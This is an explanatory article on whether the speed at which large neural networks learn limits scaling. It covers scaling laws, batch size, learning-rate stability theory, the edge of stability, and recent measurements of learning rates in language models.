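# How fast large neural networks can learn, and whether that limits scaling

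## What learning speed means and why it could limit scaling

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit in one layer influences the units in the next. Large language models, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, have billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network predicts well.

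Since about 2020, developers have made language models more capable largely by scaling them, which means using more weights, data and computing power. Money, chips, electricity and the supply of text are familiar limits on scaling. The learning process itself may be a less familiar one. Training corrects the weights in small steps that must happen one after another, so if a larger network needs many more steps, training it might take years however much hardware its developer buys.

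### How a network learns

Language models train on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better predictions, but the loss can't reach zero because some of what people write is unpredictable.

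The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Gradient descent uses the list to move every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The developer sets the learning rate. If a weight has a gradient of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight falls by 0.0005. A very small learning rate wastes computation, while a very large one moves the weights past the low point they were approaching, so the loss can rise instead of falling. The learning rate at which training becomes unstable depends on how sharply the loss curves.

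Developers have trained most large language models with a refinement of this rule called Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so weights with tiny gradients and weights with huge ones move by similar amounts, set mainly by the learning rate. Some developers now use Adam for only part of a model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes models that use a newer rule, Muon, for most weights and a variant of Adam for the rest. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once, whereas Adam treats each weight separately.

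A step is one update of all the weights. Computing the gradient over the entire training set before every step would take far too much computation, so developers average it over a new sample, called a batch, for each step. The batch size is the number of tokens in that sample. As an example of current settings, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a successor model, gives a batch size of 100.6 million tokens throughout training. The learning rate rose linearly to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there until the model had processed 28 trillion tokens, fell to a tenth of its peak by 40 trillion, and stayed at that lower value until training ended at 45 trillion.

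### Four measures of learning speed

Learning speed is how quickly a network improves, measured per training step, per example, per unit of computation, or per day. For a language model, the examples are tokens. Researchers call improvement per example "sample efficiency". People are comparing sample efficiency when they remark that a child needs far less language than a chatbot does. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

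A larger network can learn faster by one of these measures and slower by another. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion and found that the larger ones reached a given loss in fewer steps and from fewer tokens. But each token takes more arithmetic in a larger network, and for any target loss, one size needed the least computation. A network above that size learned faster per step and per token but slower per FLOP. It could also learn faster per day if its developer had enough chips to do the extra arithmetic.

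Changing the batch size also affects the measures differently. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so each step makes more progress, but it also uses more tokens. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra tokens improve each step very little. Faster chips change only the number of days training takes. The claim that networks "learn slowly" is therefore incomplete without a measure, and a limit on one measure need not limit the others.

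### How the measures connect

Three identities tie the counts together. Let N be the number of weights, B the batch size in tokens, S the number of steps and D the total number of tokens that the network processes. Then:

- D = B × S
- C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP
- serial training time = S × the time per step

The 6 in the formula for compute comes from Kaplan and colleagues. To make a prediction about one token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so N weights take about 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find the gradient takes roughly twice as many, another 4N. The estimate leaves out some smaller groups of operations, such as those that grow with the length of the passage.

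Take a network with 70 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 70 billion × 10 trillion, or about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure doesn't settle how long the training takes. The number of steps depends on the batch size:

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Serial training time at 1 second a step | At 3 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 million | 12 days | 35 days |
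| 1 million | 10 million | 116 days | 347 days |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 3.2 years | 9.5 years |

Every row uses the same amount of compute, but the number of chips that can share it at any moment differs. Suppose one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A batch of 10 million tokens then keeps about 3,500 chips busy for three seconds. A batch of 100,000 tokens requires a hundredth of the arithmetic, enough to keep only about 100 chips busy for one second. To finish the small-batch run in 35 days as well, the developer would have to spread each batch over all 3,500 chips and complete a step every 0.03 seconds. Step times can't shrink indefinitely, because data must pass through the network's layers in order and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin.

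### Why larger networks train on more data

The example would matter less if developers could enlarge a network without changing the rest of its training, and for a while they nearly did. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. In keeping with that advice, several of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 differed greatly in size but were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

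Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the split between size and data that gave the lowest loss for fixed compute. They found with all three of their methods of analysis that both should grow at about the same rate, roughly with the square root of compute. Ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the weights and 3.2 times the tokens. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, because Kaplan's group had planned the same long decline for every model and read off losses partway through, which made short training look worse than it is. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small.

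As a test, Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It also scored higher on nearly every other test they ran. Because of the cost, this was the group's only comparison at that scale.

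The reason for growing both together is visible in the formula they fitted:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of text itself, the second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by finite training. (A and B are fitted constants, and B is not the batch size.) *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, fitted the formula again more carefully. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, its constants give about 0.081 for the second term and 0.075 for the third. An infinitely large network trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would remove only the second term. Raising the data to 10 trillion tokens would halve the third. Other groups have also found that network size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, though one study found that better data lowers the number of tokens needed per weight.

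Hoffmann's estimates imply a little over 20 tokens per weight, or 21.2 trillion tokens for a network of a trillion weights. Developers have since gone far beyond that ratio because, as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains, a small model trained for longer than the optimum is cheaper to run than a large one. In August 2025, *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that the ratio had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 among models with downloadable weights, and that recent ones used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI's accompanying table lists Llama 3-70B at 214 tokens per weight and Kimi K2 at 484.

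The figure for Kimi K2 counts only active weights. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion tokens of training data. That is about 670 tokens per active weight but about 21 per weight overall, almost exactly the old ratio. Hoffmann's models were all dense, with every weight active for every token, so the result doesn't show which count to use for mixtures of experts.

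So far, models trained on many more tokens have not taken many more steps. Kaplan's standard run in 2020 took 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or about 131 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, which divided by its batch size gives about 447,000 steps. The data grew more than 340-fold but the number of steps less than doubled, because the batch size also grew. Dividing tokens by batch size gives an exact step count only when the batch size stays fixed during training, as it did in these two runs. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) surveys recent open models and finds that most change their batch size during training, usually in jumps that their developers chose by rule of thumb.

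### The bottleneck argument

The case that learning speed limits scaling has four premises:

1. General capability, meaning competence across most kinds of intellectual work, needs larger networks.
2. Larger networks need more training.
3. Each step can change a network only so much.
4. Steps are serial: each must wait for the one before.

If all four premises hold, serial training time grows with the size of the network, and beyond some size training takes too long to be worth doing. This conclusion also assumes that the time per step doesn't shrink fast enough to make up for the growing number of steps, which the premises don't state.

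*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, makes an informal case for the middle step of this argument. Its author, who reports having done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, holds that a system can only infer what follows from abstractions it already has. For example, it can't learn exponentiation before multiplication. The author concludes that this limits how much a system can learn in the next step of training, especially early on, so training must be slow. The author thinks this rules out reaching superintelligence quickly from nothing, but not superintelligence itself, and concedes that the post doesn't define "fast" rigorously.

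In the replies, one commenter said that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, could reach superhuman play in an afternoon. The author told another reader that several million games of Go still count as a lot of processing. Both can be right, because the commenter was counting hours and the author was counting examples and computation. The bottleneck argument above concerns steps and days.

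To test whether general capability needs larger networks, researchers can compare sufficiently trained networks of different sizes on a broad range of tasks. If a small network matched a much larger one after longer training, or a method added capability without adding weights, that would be evidence against the claim. A low loss alone is weak evidence either way, because predicting web text well is only loosely related to many of the skills people care about.

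"More training" could mean more tokens or more steps, but only more steps lengthen the serial training time. Studies that vary the batch size can separate the two. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens*, replaces the single data term in Hoffmann's formula with one term for batch size and another for steps. Fitted to a large set of training runs, the new formula implies that the best batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.57, so steps grow as the number of tokens to the power 0.43. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, steps rise 32-fold if tokens grow as Hoffmann's group recommends and the batch size never changes. They rise about 4.5-fold with Schaipp's exponent, and only about 1.2-fold with the exponent that Kaplan's group estimated. None of these figures was measured at the scale in question, and Schaipp's fit has a known flaw. On one of its two datasets,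 it puts the unpredictability of text near zero, which can't be right.

Researchers can test the premise that each step can change a network only so much in several ways. They can work out in theory how large a learning rate a network tolerates, find by experiment the largest rate that works as networks grow, or count the steps a network takes to form a particular skill or visual feature. A more direct test would be to train a very large network for few steps and measure how much it learns. Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a similar test, which would train models with several trillion weights for relatively few steps at high, cyclical learning rates, then try them on hard examples in arithmetic and image classification. Good results would show that a single step can accomplish more than it does in current practice.

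Gradient descent takes steps one after another by definition, so the open question is how much work can fit in each step. The relevant measurements cover the critical batch size, how it changes during training, and training methods that let groups of chips work for a while without waiting for each other.

Whether learning speed limits scaling also depends on how long a training run can reasonably last. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, because chips and algorithms improve while a long run is under way. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) assumes three months instead and calculates that the largest run that fits is about 10³¹ FLOP under its baseline assumptions. The duration of real training runs, and the time each step takes, can show how close developers are to these limits.

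## What theory says about the size of a training step

The third premise of the bottleneck argument is that each training step can change a network by only a limited amount. Whether this is true depends largely on how high the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable. Theory on this question is about learning speed per step, not per example or per day.

No theory yet covers a full-size language model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is emerging, but acknowledges that developers still rely on methods found largely by trial and error. So far, researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly and have measured some regularities in small real networks.

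### The stability limit

Suppose the weights move along a single direction, and the loss along that direction forms a parabola. Most smooth losses look like this close to a minimum:

loss = ½ × h × x²

Here x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. The slope at x is h × x, so one step of gradient descent gives:

new x = x − learning rate × h × x = (1 − learning rate × h) × x

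Every step multiplies the error by the same factor, which is 1 minus the product of the learning rate and h. If the product is 0.5, each step halves the error, and if it is 1, a single step removes the error. If it is 1.5, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum but end up closer to it. If it is above 2, the factor is below −1, so each overshoot is larger than the last and training diverges.

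A network has as many directions as it has weights. On a quadratic loss, it is possible to choose the directions so that the error along each one changes independently of the others. The sharpest direction then sets the limit for all of them:

learning rate < 2 / largest curvature

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1, which limit the learning rate to 0.1. At a rate of 0.09, gradient descent converges in both directions. At 0.11, it diverges along the sharp direction, even though the flat direction alone would allow any rate up to 2.

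### Why flat directions take so many steps

The limit matters most when curvatures differ widely. Take two directions with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, and a learning rate of 0.01:

| | Sharp direction (curvature 100) | Flat direction (curvature 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Each step multiplies the error by | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Steps to halve the error | 1 | about 6,900 |
| Learning rate that would remove the error in one step | 0.01 | 100 |

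Gradient descent fits the sharp direction in one step but takes thousands more to fit the flat one. Raising the learning rate helps very little, because the limit here is 0.02, and even just below it, halving the error in the flat direction would take about 3,500 steps.

The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which is 10,000 in this example. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) includes a proof that, in linear regression, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number. If the curvature of the nth direction falls as n^−α, learning N directions takes a number of steps proportional to N^α. With α equal to 1, ten times as many directions would need ten times as many steps. This is perhaps the simplest theoretical reason to expect larger networks to need more steps. But it assumes that training must finish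 learning along every direction, and a network can often reach a low loss when its weights have barely moved along the flattest directions.

Developers can also ease the problem in two ways. One is momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Successive steps along a sharp direction tend to point opposite ways and partly cancel, while those along a flat direction point the same way and build up. On a quadratic loss with the best settings, the number of steps needed grows with the square root of the condition number. In the example, the flat direction's error would eventually halve about every 35 steps. Momentum also raises the stability limit. Cohen's group shows that if the fraction is β, the limit becomes (2 + 2β) divided by the largest curvature. For the common choice of β = 0.9, that is nearly double the limit without momentum.

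Preconditioning rescales the gradient so that different directions have similar curvature. If gradient descent could divide each direction's gradient by that direction's curvature, it would reach the minimum of a quadratic loss in one step. Doing so exactly requires a number for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10²¹ numbers for a network with 70 billion weights. Adam approximates this by rescaling each weight's gradient separately, which takes far less memory and computation but can't fully correct a flat direction that combines many weights.

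### How many directions add up to a power law

The error along any one direction of a quadratic loss shrinks exponentially, but the total loss can fall far more slowly because there are always flatter directions still to learn. *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (Velikanov and Yarotsky, 2021) works out how this happens in linearised networks, which are approximations where the output changes in proportion to any change in the weights. This is nearly true of certain very wide networks whose individual weights hardly move.

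Number the directions from sharpest to flattest. Suppose that the curvature of the nth falls as n^−ν, and that all the directions beyond the nth together contribute a loss that falls as n^−κ. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. By time t, gradient descent has mostly learned the directions with curvature well above 1/t and has hardly changed those with curvature well below it. The number it has learned is therefore proportional to t^(1/ν). Only the loss from the remaining directions is left:

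loss ∝ t^(−κ/ν)

With a fixed batch size, this has the same form as the data term in Hoffmann's scaling formula. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) contains a theorem on when power laws appear in two components of the loss. Whether they appear depends on the combined weight of directions with curvature near zero, so the individual curvatures don't have to follow a power law.

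The exponents can be small. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2022), in *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions*, trained a linearised network to classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They measured ν at about 1.37 and κ at about 0.34, and the loss fell roughly as the number of steps to the power −0.25 until very late in training. At that rate, halving the loss takes 16 times as many steps. Momentum on a suitable schedule can double the exponent, so halving the loss takes only four times as many. In their experiments, the faster rate appeared both on practical quadratic problems and in training ordinary nonlinear networks.

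In a 2021 paper, the loss falls as a power of training time, with an exponent that depends on the data and on what the network is learning. For a network with one hidden layer that learns whether a point lies inside some region of d-dimensional space, the exponent is 1/(d + 1). Halving the loss then takes 8 times as long in two dimensions and 32 times as long in four. The theory treats the network as infinitely wide, so these figures don't show whether a larger finite network would learn faster or slower.

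Similar models can account for the effect of changing the learning rate during training. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) derives an empirical formula for loss curves from a quadratic loss with noisy gradients and power-law curvatures, but acknowledges that this doesn't capture the full complexity of deep learning. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (Colomban, Bach and Schaipp, 2026) solves a case in which each step uses a single example. The learning rate must then stay below 2 divided by the sum of all the curvatures, instead of 2 divided by the largest curvature. If the nth curvature falls as n^−1.5, this limit is about 2.6 times lower. The paper also shows that the best starting learning rate shrinks as the planned run gets longer, because noise leaves an error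 that grows with the learning rate.

### Deep linear networks

A quadratic loss has fixed curvature, but the layers of a real network multiply one another's effects, so the slope for a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the others. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied this effect in deep linear networks, which have several layers with no nonlinear operations between them. Such a network can represent only what a single layer could, but its weights still follow complicated paths during training, which makes it a useful test case.

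Saxe's group split the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. In data about living things, the difference between plants and animals might be a strong pattern and the difference between two kinds of finch a weak one. Suppose a network with one hidden layer currently represents a pattern with strength u. Under simple starting conditions, each step changes u by about:

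2 × learning rate × u × (s − u)

If u is close to zero, the change is tiny. As u grows, learning speeds up, and it slows again as u approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, which resembles the plateaus and sudden improvements that researchers see in larger networks. If u starts at a small value ε, the number of steps until it comes within ε of s is about:

ln(s/ε) / (learning rate × s)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and ε of 0.0001, a pattern of strength 10 takes about 1,150 steps to learn, one of strength 1 takes 9,200, and one of strength 0.1 takes 69,000. The time to learn a pattern is nearly inversely proportional to its strength, so the network learns stronger patterns first.

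A deeper network does not necessarily need many more training steps. Saxe's group found that the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, but each step in a deeper network changes more layers at once, and the two effects nearly cancel. They trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, choosing the best learning rate for each depth. When the starting weights were random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the size of any signal that passes through them, the number of steps levelled off as depth increased. With a common method of choosing random starting weights, it kept rising. Each step also takes longer in a deeper network, so training time would grow even if the number of steps stayed constant.

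A nonlinear network followed similar curves in one of the group's tests, though they thought this probably depended on the problem. They expected their solutions to be most accurate early in training, when some nonlinear networks behave almost linearly.

### The edge of stability

In real networks, the curvature also changes during training, partly in response to the learning rate. Cohen's group tracked the largest curvature, which they call sharpness, while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses the whole training set and the gradient has no sampling noise. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached the stability limit, 2 divided by the learning rate. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction. On a quadratic loss they would have diverged, but in these networks the sharpness stopped rising and hovered near the limit,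 and the loss kept falling, though no longer at every step. Cohen's group named this condition the edge of stability.

One experiment shows that a fixed limit on the learning rate can be misleading. Researchers trained VGG, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout training would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. That rate implies a sharpness limit of 12.5, so the network must have passed through much flatter regions.

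In another experiment, the group trained a smaller network with a learning rate of 0.01 until its sharpness levelled off near 200. When they cut the learning rate by a third, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit of 300. The curvature that seems to restrict the learning rate is therefore partly a result of the learning rate the developer chose.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the weights don't diverge. Picture a valley whose walls grow steeper as it descends. Following the valley floor downhill leads to sharper curvature. Once the curvature passes the limit, the weights start to bounce between the walls. Partway up a wall, the slope also points back toward the wider part of the valley, and this effect grows with the square of the bounce. In their simplified version, let x be the size of the bounce and y the amount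 by which the sharpness exceeds the limit. At each step:

- the bounce is multiplied by about (1 + learning rate × y)
- the excess sharpness changes by about learning rate × (p − q × x² / 2)

The constant p measures how strongly ordinary training tends to increase sharpness, and q measures how steeply sharpness varies across the space of weights. At first the bounce is small and the sharpness rises. When y becomes positive, the bounce grows exponentially until its effect outweighs p, and the sharpness starts to fall. Once the sharpness drops below the limit, the bounce shrinks and the cycle can begin again. Meanwhile, the weights keep making progress along the other directions. Over many steps, gradient descent acts as if it were minimising the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2 divided by the learning rate.

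Damian's analysis assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time. It also assumes that sharpness rises, and Cohen's group did not know why it does. Newer models describe the process in more detail. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) gives equations for the average path beneath the oscillations, but they are feasible to compute only for small networks and become less accurate at large learning rates. Marion's *Edge Flow* (2026) tracks the centre, direction and size of the oscillations separately, which takes at least about three times as much computation as ordinary gradient descent. His equations reproduced the bursts of higher loss in a small image network. Both models take the learning rate as given, and neither gives a rule for how the highest usable rate changes with network size.

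These findings weaken the third premise but don't overturn it. Raising the learning rate can often push the network into a region where the higher rate works, but only up to a point. VGG's initial sharpness of 6.3 implies a learning rate limit of about 0.32 at the start of training. Cohen's group cites earlier work in which networks that began above their limit sometimes, but not always, jumped to a flatter region and trained successfully. Larger networks may also behave differently, since the group saw less sharpening in wider ones.

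The exact rule applies only to full-batch training. With smaller batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although high learning rates still lead to flatter regions. Most of the tests used small image networks, and one used a small language model.

### A lower bound on training time

Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues (2023), in *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*, asked how quickly training could possibly take a network from its starting weights to its final ones, whereas stability limits concern the size of a single step. They adapted a result from thermodynamics that limits how fast a physical system can change from one state to another.

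The simplest version assumes no noise and a learning rate so small that the weights move continuously downhill. Their speed then equals the slope of the loss, and the loss falls at a rate equal to the speed squared. Covering the same distance in less time requires a higher speed, which uses up more loss. This gives:

learning rate × steps ≥ (distance moved)² / (fall in loss)

If the weights move a distance of 10 while the loss falls by 2, the right-hand side is 50. Training then takes at least 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, or 500 at 0.1. The bound alone sets no minimum number of steps because it doesn't limit the learning rate, as Seroussi's group acknowledges. The continuous approximation fails at high learning rates, and the bound doesn't show at what rate this happens.

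When training includes random noise, entropy production, which measures how irreversible the process is, replaces the fall in loss. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) uses a similar inequality in the other direction, to find the least entropy learning must produce in a given time.

Seroussi's group then compared actual training time with the bound. For linearised networks with power-law curvatures, they found that learning can be optimal "in a scaling sense", meaning that training time stays at a roughly constant multiple of the minimum as the dataset grows. This happens if the initial error is spread fairly evenly across directions. If most of the error is in the sharpest directions, the multiple grows with the dataset.

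They tested the idea on a five-layer image network trained on 500 to 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. After a short, inefficient opening phase, the ratio of actual to minimum time stayed roughly constant. The path the weights followed was also only a constant factor longer than a straight line. But they kept the learning rates at or below 0.0001 to match the theory, and the networks reached only 30% to 47% accuracy on new images.

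Training is "optimal" here only in comparison with other continuous processes that connect the same starting and final weights with the same total fall in loss. Another method might reach different weights that work equally well and are closer to the start. Linearised networks are also a poor guide to what real networks can learn, because their internal features stay essentially fixed and training only changes how the network combines them. Much of the value of deep learning comes from learning new features. The test network's features did change somewhat, and the results still resembled the theory, but Seroussi's group leaves both feature learning and realistic learning rates to future work.

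### A model in which the learning rate grows

Optimizers such as Adam and Muon rescale their updates, so the size of a step doesn't simply follow the size of the gradient. Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, isolated this feature by giving every update the same length. As training progresses and the gradient shrinks, the effective learning rate rises:

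effective learning rate = base learning rate / length of the gradient

The model network has fixed random features and data with power-law curvatures. If the loss would fall as steps^−r without rescaling, with r below 1, rescaling changes the exponent r to 2r / (1 − r). In the MNIST example, r is 0.25 and the new exponent is about 0.67, so halving the loss would take 2.8 times as many steps instead of 16 times as many. When r is 1, the loss falls exponentially with rescaling, and when r is larger, in the idealised equations it reaches zero in a finite time.

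The acceleration doesn't last. The effective learning rate keeps rising until something stops it, and what stops it determines whether more hardware or a larger network can reduce the number of steps:

- **Network width.** If the network is too narrow to represent the target, the remaining error keeps the gradient from shrinking. Making the network wider can then raise the effective learning rate. For some kinds of data, it rises so much that a wider network reaches the same loss in fewer steps with about the same compute.
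- **Noise from small batches.** Larger batches allow a higher effective learning rate. At first, they reduce the number of steps with little extra compute.
- **Curvature.** With large enough batches, the effective learning rate stops near 2 divided by the largest curvature. Once the network has more than enough width, neither larger batches nor more width can then reduce the number of steps without a substantial increase in compute.

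In the first case, a larger network doesn't have to take more steps, but this applies only when the smaller network is short of capacity. Lavie's group tested the theory on linearised versions of ResNet, another image network, which learned to separate living from non-living things in pictures. Their measurements imply an exponent of about 0.08 without rescaling and 0.18 with it. As predicted, the loss followed the faster curve at first and then slowed toward the ordinary one. Compute efficiency was highest with the narrowest networks and smallest batches, which also matched the theory for this dataset. The features in a linearised network don't change, so its curvature stays fixed too. The model therefore leaves out how Cohen's networks moved into flatter regions when the learning rate was high.

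## Measurements of the learning rate in language models

Developers usually choose a learning rate by training copies of a small model at several rates. They take the rate that gives the lowest loss and adjust it for the full-size run. This finds a good value but doesn't show why it works. The best rate might be the highest one at which training stays stable, a limit set by the curvature of the loss. It might be lower, because gradients from small batches are noisy and large steps amplify the noise. It might also depend on the length of the run, since a longer run can make the same progress with smaller steps.

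Whether noise or curvature limits the learning rate matters for scaling. Larger batches reduce noise, so a developer with more chips can raise the learning rate if noise is the limit. Extra chips don't help in the same way with curvature. Most of the evidence here is about learning speed per step.

### Searching for the edge of stability

Cohen's group found the edge of stability mainly in small image networks trained on the full dataset at every step. Language models train on random batches, and their curvature varies from one batch to the next, which can cause instability on its own. Comparing the largest curvature with 2 divided by the learning rate is therefore not enough. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the limit by simulation instead, in models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each saved checkpoint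 they took these steps:

1. Replace the loss on each batch with a quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature at that point.
2. Freeze Adam's scaling of each weight.
3. Simulate 25 or 50 steps of training on the quadratic at several learning rates near the real one, using the same batches each time.
4. Record the lowest rate at which the weights run away.

If that rate was within 10% of the rate in use, they counted the checkpoint as being at the edge.

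At most checkpoints, the simulated quadratic diverges at every learning rate, even though real training remains stable. This happens because the loss curves downward along some directions, as it would at the top of a hill. Each step along such a direction multiplies the distance from the hilltop by 1 − learning rate × curvature, which is above 1 when the curvature is negative. With a curvature of −5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the factor is 1.05, and the distance grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. Cutting the learning rate to 0.001 only makes the same growth take about ten times as long.

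Cai's group call this condition the "edge of convexity" when the downward curvature is small compared with the largest upward curvature. In their models, the downward curvature was usually less than a tenth as large after the learning rate's initial rise. To remove the effect, they added a penalty that raises the curvature in every direction by the size of the most negative curvature. Any remaining divergence should then come from too high a learning rate.

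Many of the more than 3,000 checkpoints tested, which came from over 100 training runs, were at the edge of stability. In the three larger model sizes, 60% of checkpoints at the three lowest peak learning rates were at the edge. The effect disappeared under two conditions, both studied in the 43-million-weight model.

One was a low learning rate. When the group abruptly cut a rate of 0.002 to 60% of its value or less, no later checkpoint was at the edge. After a milder cut to 70%, training was back at the edge at 26 of 36 later checkpoints when the starting rate was 0.008, but at none when it was 0.0005. In the image network described earlier, curvature climbed back to the limit after a similar cut. In language models, this apparently happens only when the rate after the cut is high enough.

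The other condition was a small batch. With 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the model left the edge early, and after step 3,600 none of the tested rates made the simulation diverge. With 512 or 1,024 sequences, the model stayed near the edge for most of training. Across five datasets, the edge tended to appear at larger batch sizes where the critical batch size was larger.

### The best rate can exceed the limit

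In another experiment, Cai's group trained models of three sizes at eight peak learning rates, each double the last. They used 20 tokens per weight, close to Hoffmann's ratio.

| Weights | Layers | Width | Training tokens | Highest peak rate that stayed near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 million | 12 | 768 | 2.1 billion | 0.01 |
| 344 million | 24 | 1,024 | 6.9 billion | 0.005 |
| 787 million | 36 | 1,280 | 15.7 billion | 0.00125 |

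The last column falls eightfold while the number of weights rises less than eightfold. This is consistent with the premise that larger networks must take smaller steps, but depth, width, batch size and training length all increased together, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered the limit. Each limit is also uncertain by about a factor of two, because each tested rate was double the one before.

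The best learning rate did not follow the limit closely. The largest model did best at a peak rate of 0.0025, twice the highest rate that stayed near the limit. The group's counts imply that the rate in use was more than 10% above the estimated limit in at least four of that run's ten checkpoints. Much higher rates were harmful. At 0.04, the final loss was worse, and the estimated limit averaged a tenth of the rate in use.

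The 43-million-weight model trained for 10,000 steps, and its best peak learning rate was 0.004. The largest model has 18 times as many weights and trained for about as many steps, but its best rate was only 40% lower. This rough comparison of two models suggests that the best rate can fall much more slowly than model size grows. Curvature seems to set the approximate scale of a good learning rate, but not a strict upper limit.

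### Noise or curvature

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* that stability still matters when batches are small, because a different kind of instability takes over. Cai's small-batch result, taken alone, would suggest that stability stops mattering.

Consider a single direction in which the curvature differs between training examples, with average h and variance v. If a batch contains B examples, each step multiplies the expected squared error from earlier steps by:

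(1 − learning rate × h)² + learning rate² × v / B

The first term is the full-batch result, and the second comes from differences between batches. Suppose h is 1, v is 9 and the learning rate is 0.5. Full-batch training halves the error at every step. With one example per batch, the expression equals 2.5, so the squared error grows. With four examples, the expression equals 0.81, so it shrinks.

Stability depends on the learning rate alone when the first term dominates, and on the learning rate divided by the batch size when the second does. Changing the learning rate and batch size together can therefore distinguish the effects of noise from those of curvature.

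Meterez's group trained a model with 150 million weights, not counting the layers that translate tokens into numbers and back. It trained on 3 billion tokens in batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences, with a learning rate tuned for each batch size. At three points in each run, they simulated further training on a quadratic, with the learning rate and batch size multiplied by factors between ¼ and 4. (They could not reduce a batch of one.)

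With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size left training about equally close to instability, as expected if noise is the cause. With batches of 1,024 sequences, changing the batch size left the learning rate limit roughly the same, which suggests that curvature sets it. Halving the learning rate made the simulation stable in every case. The group conclude that most training happens within a factor of two of either the noise limit or the curvature limit.

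The two teams disagree about small batches partly because they ran different tests:

- **Settings.** Cai's group varied only the learning rate, which can reveal an instability but can't show whether noise or curvature caused it.
- **Duration.** Their simulations lasted at most 50 steps. Meterez's group simulated up to 10% of the token budget, which is about 4,600 steps with a batch of 64. An error that grows by 1% a step is only 1.6 times larger after 50 steps, and would take almost 1,200 steps to grow by the factor of 100,000.
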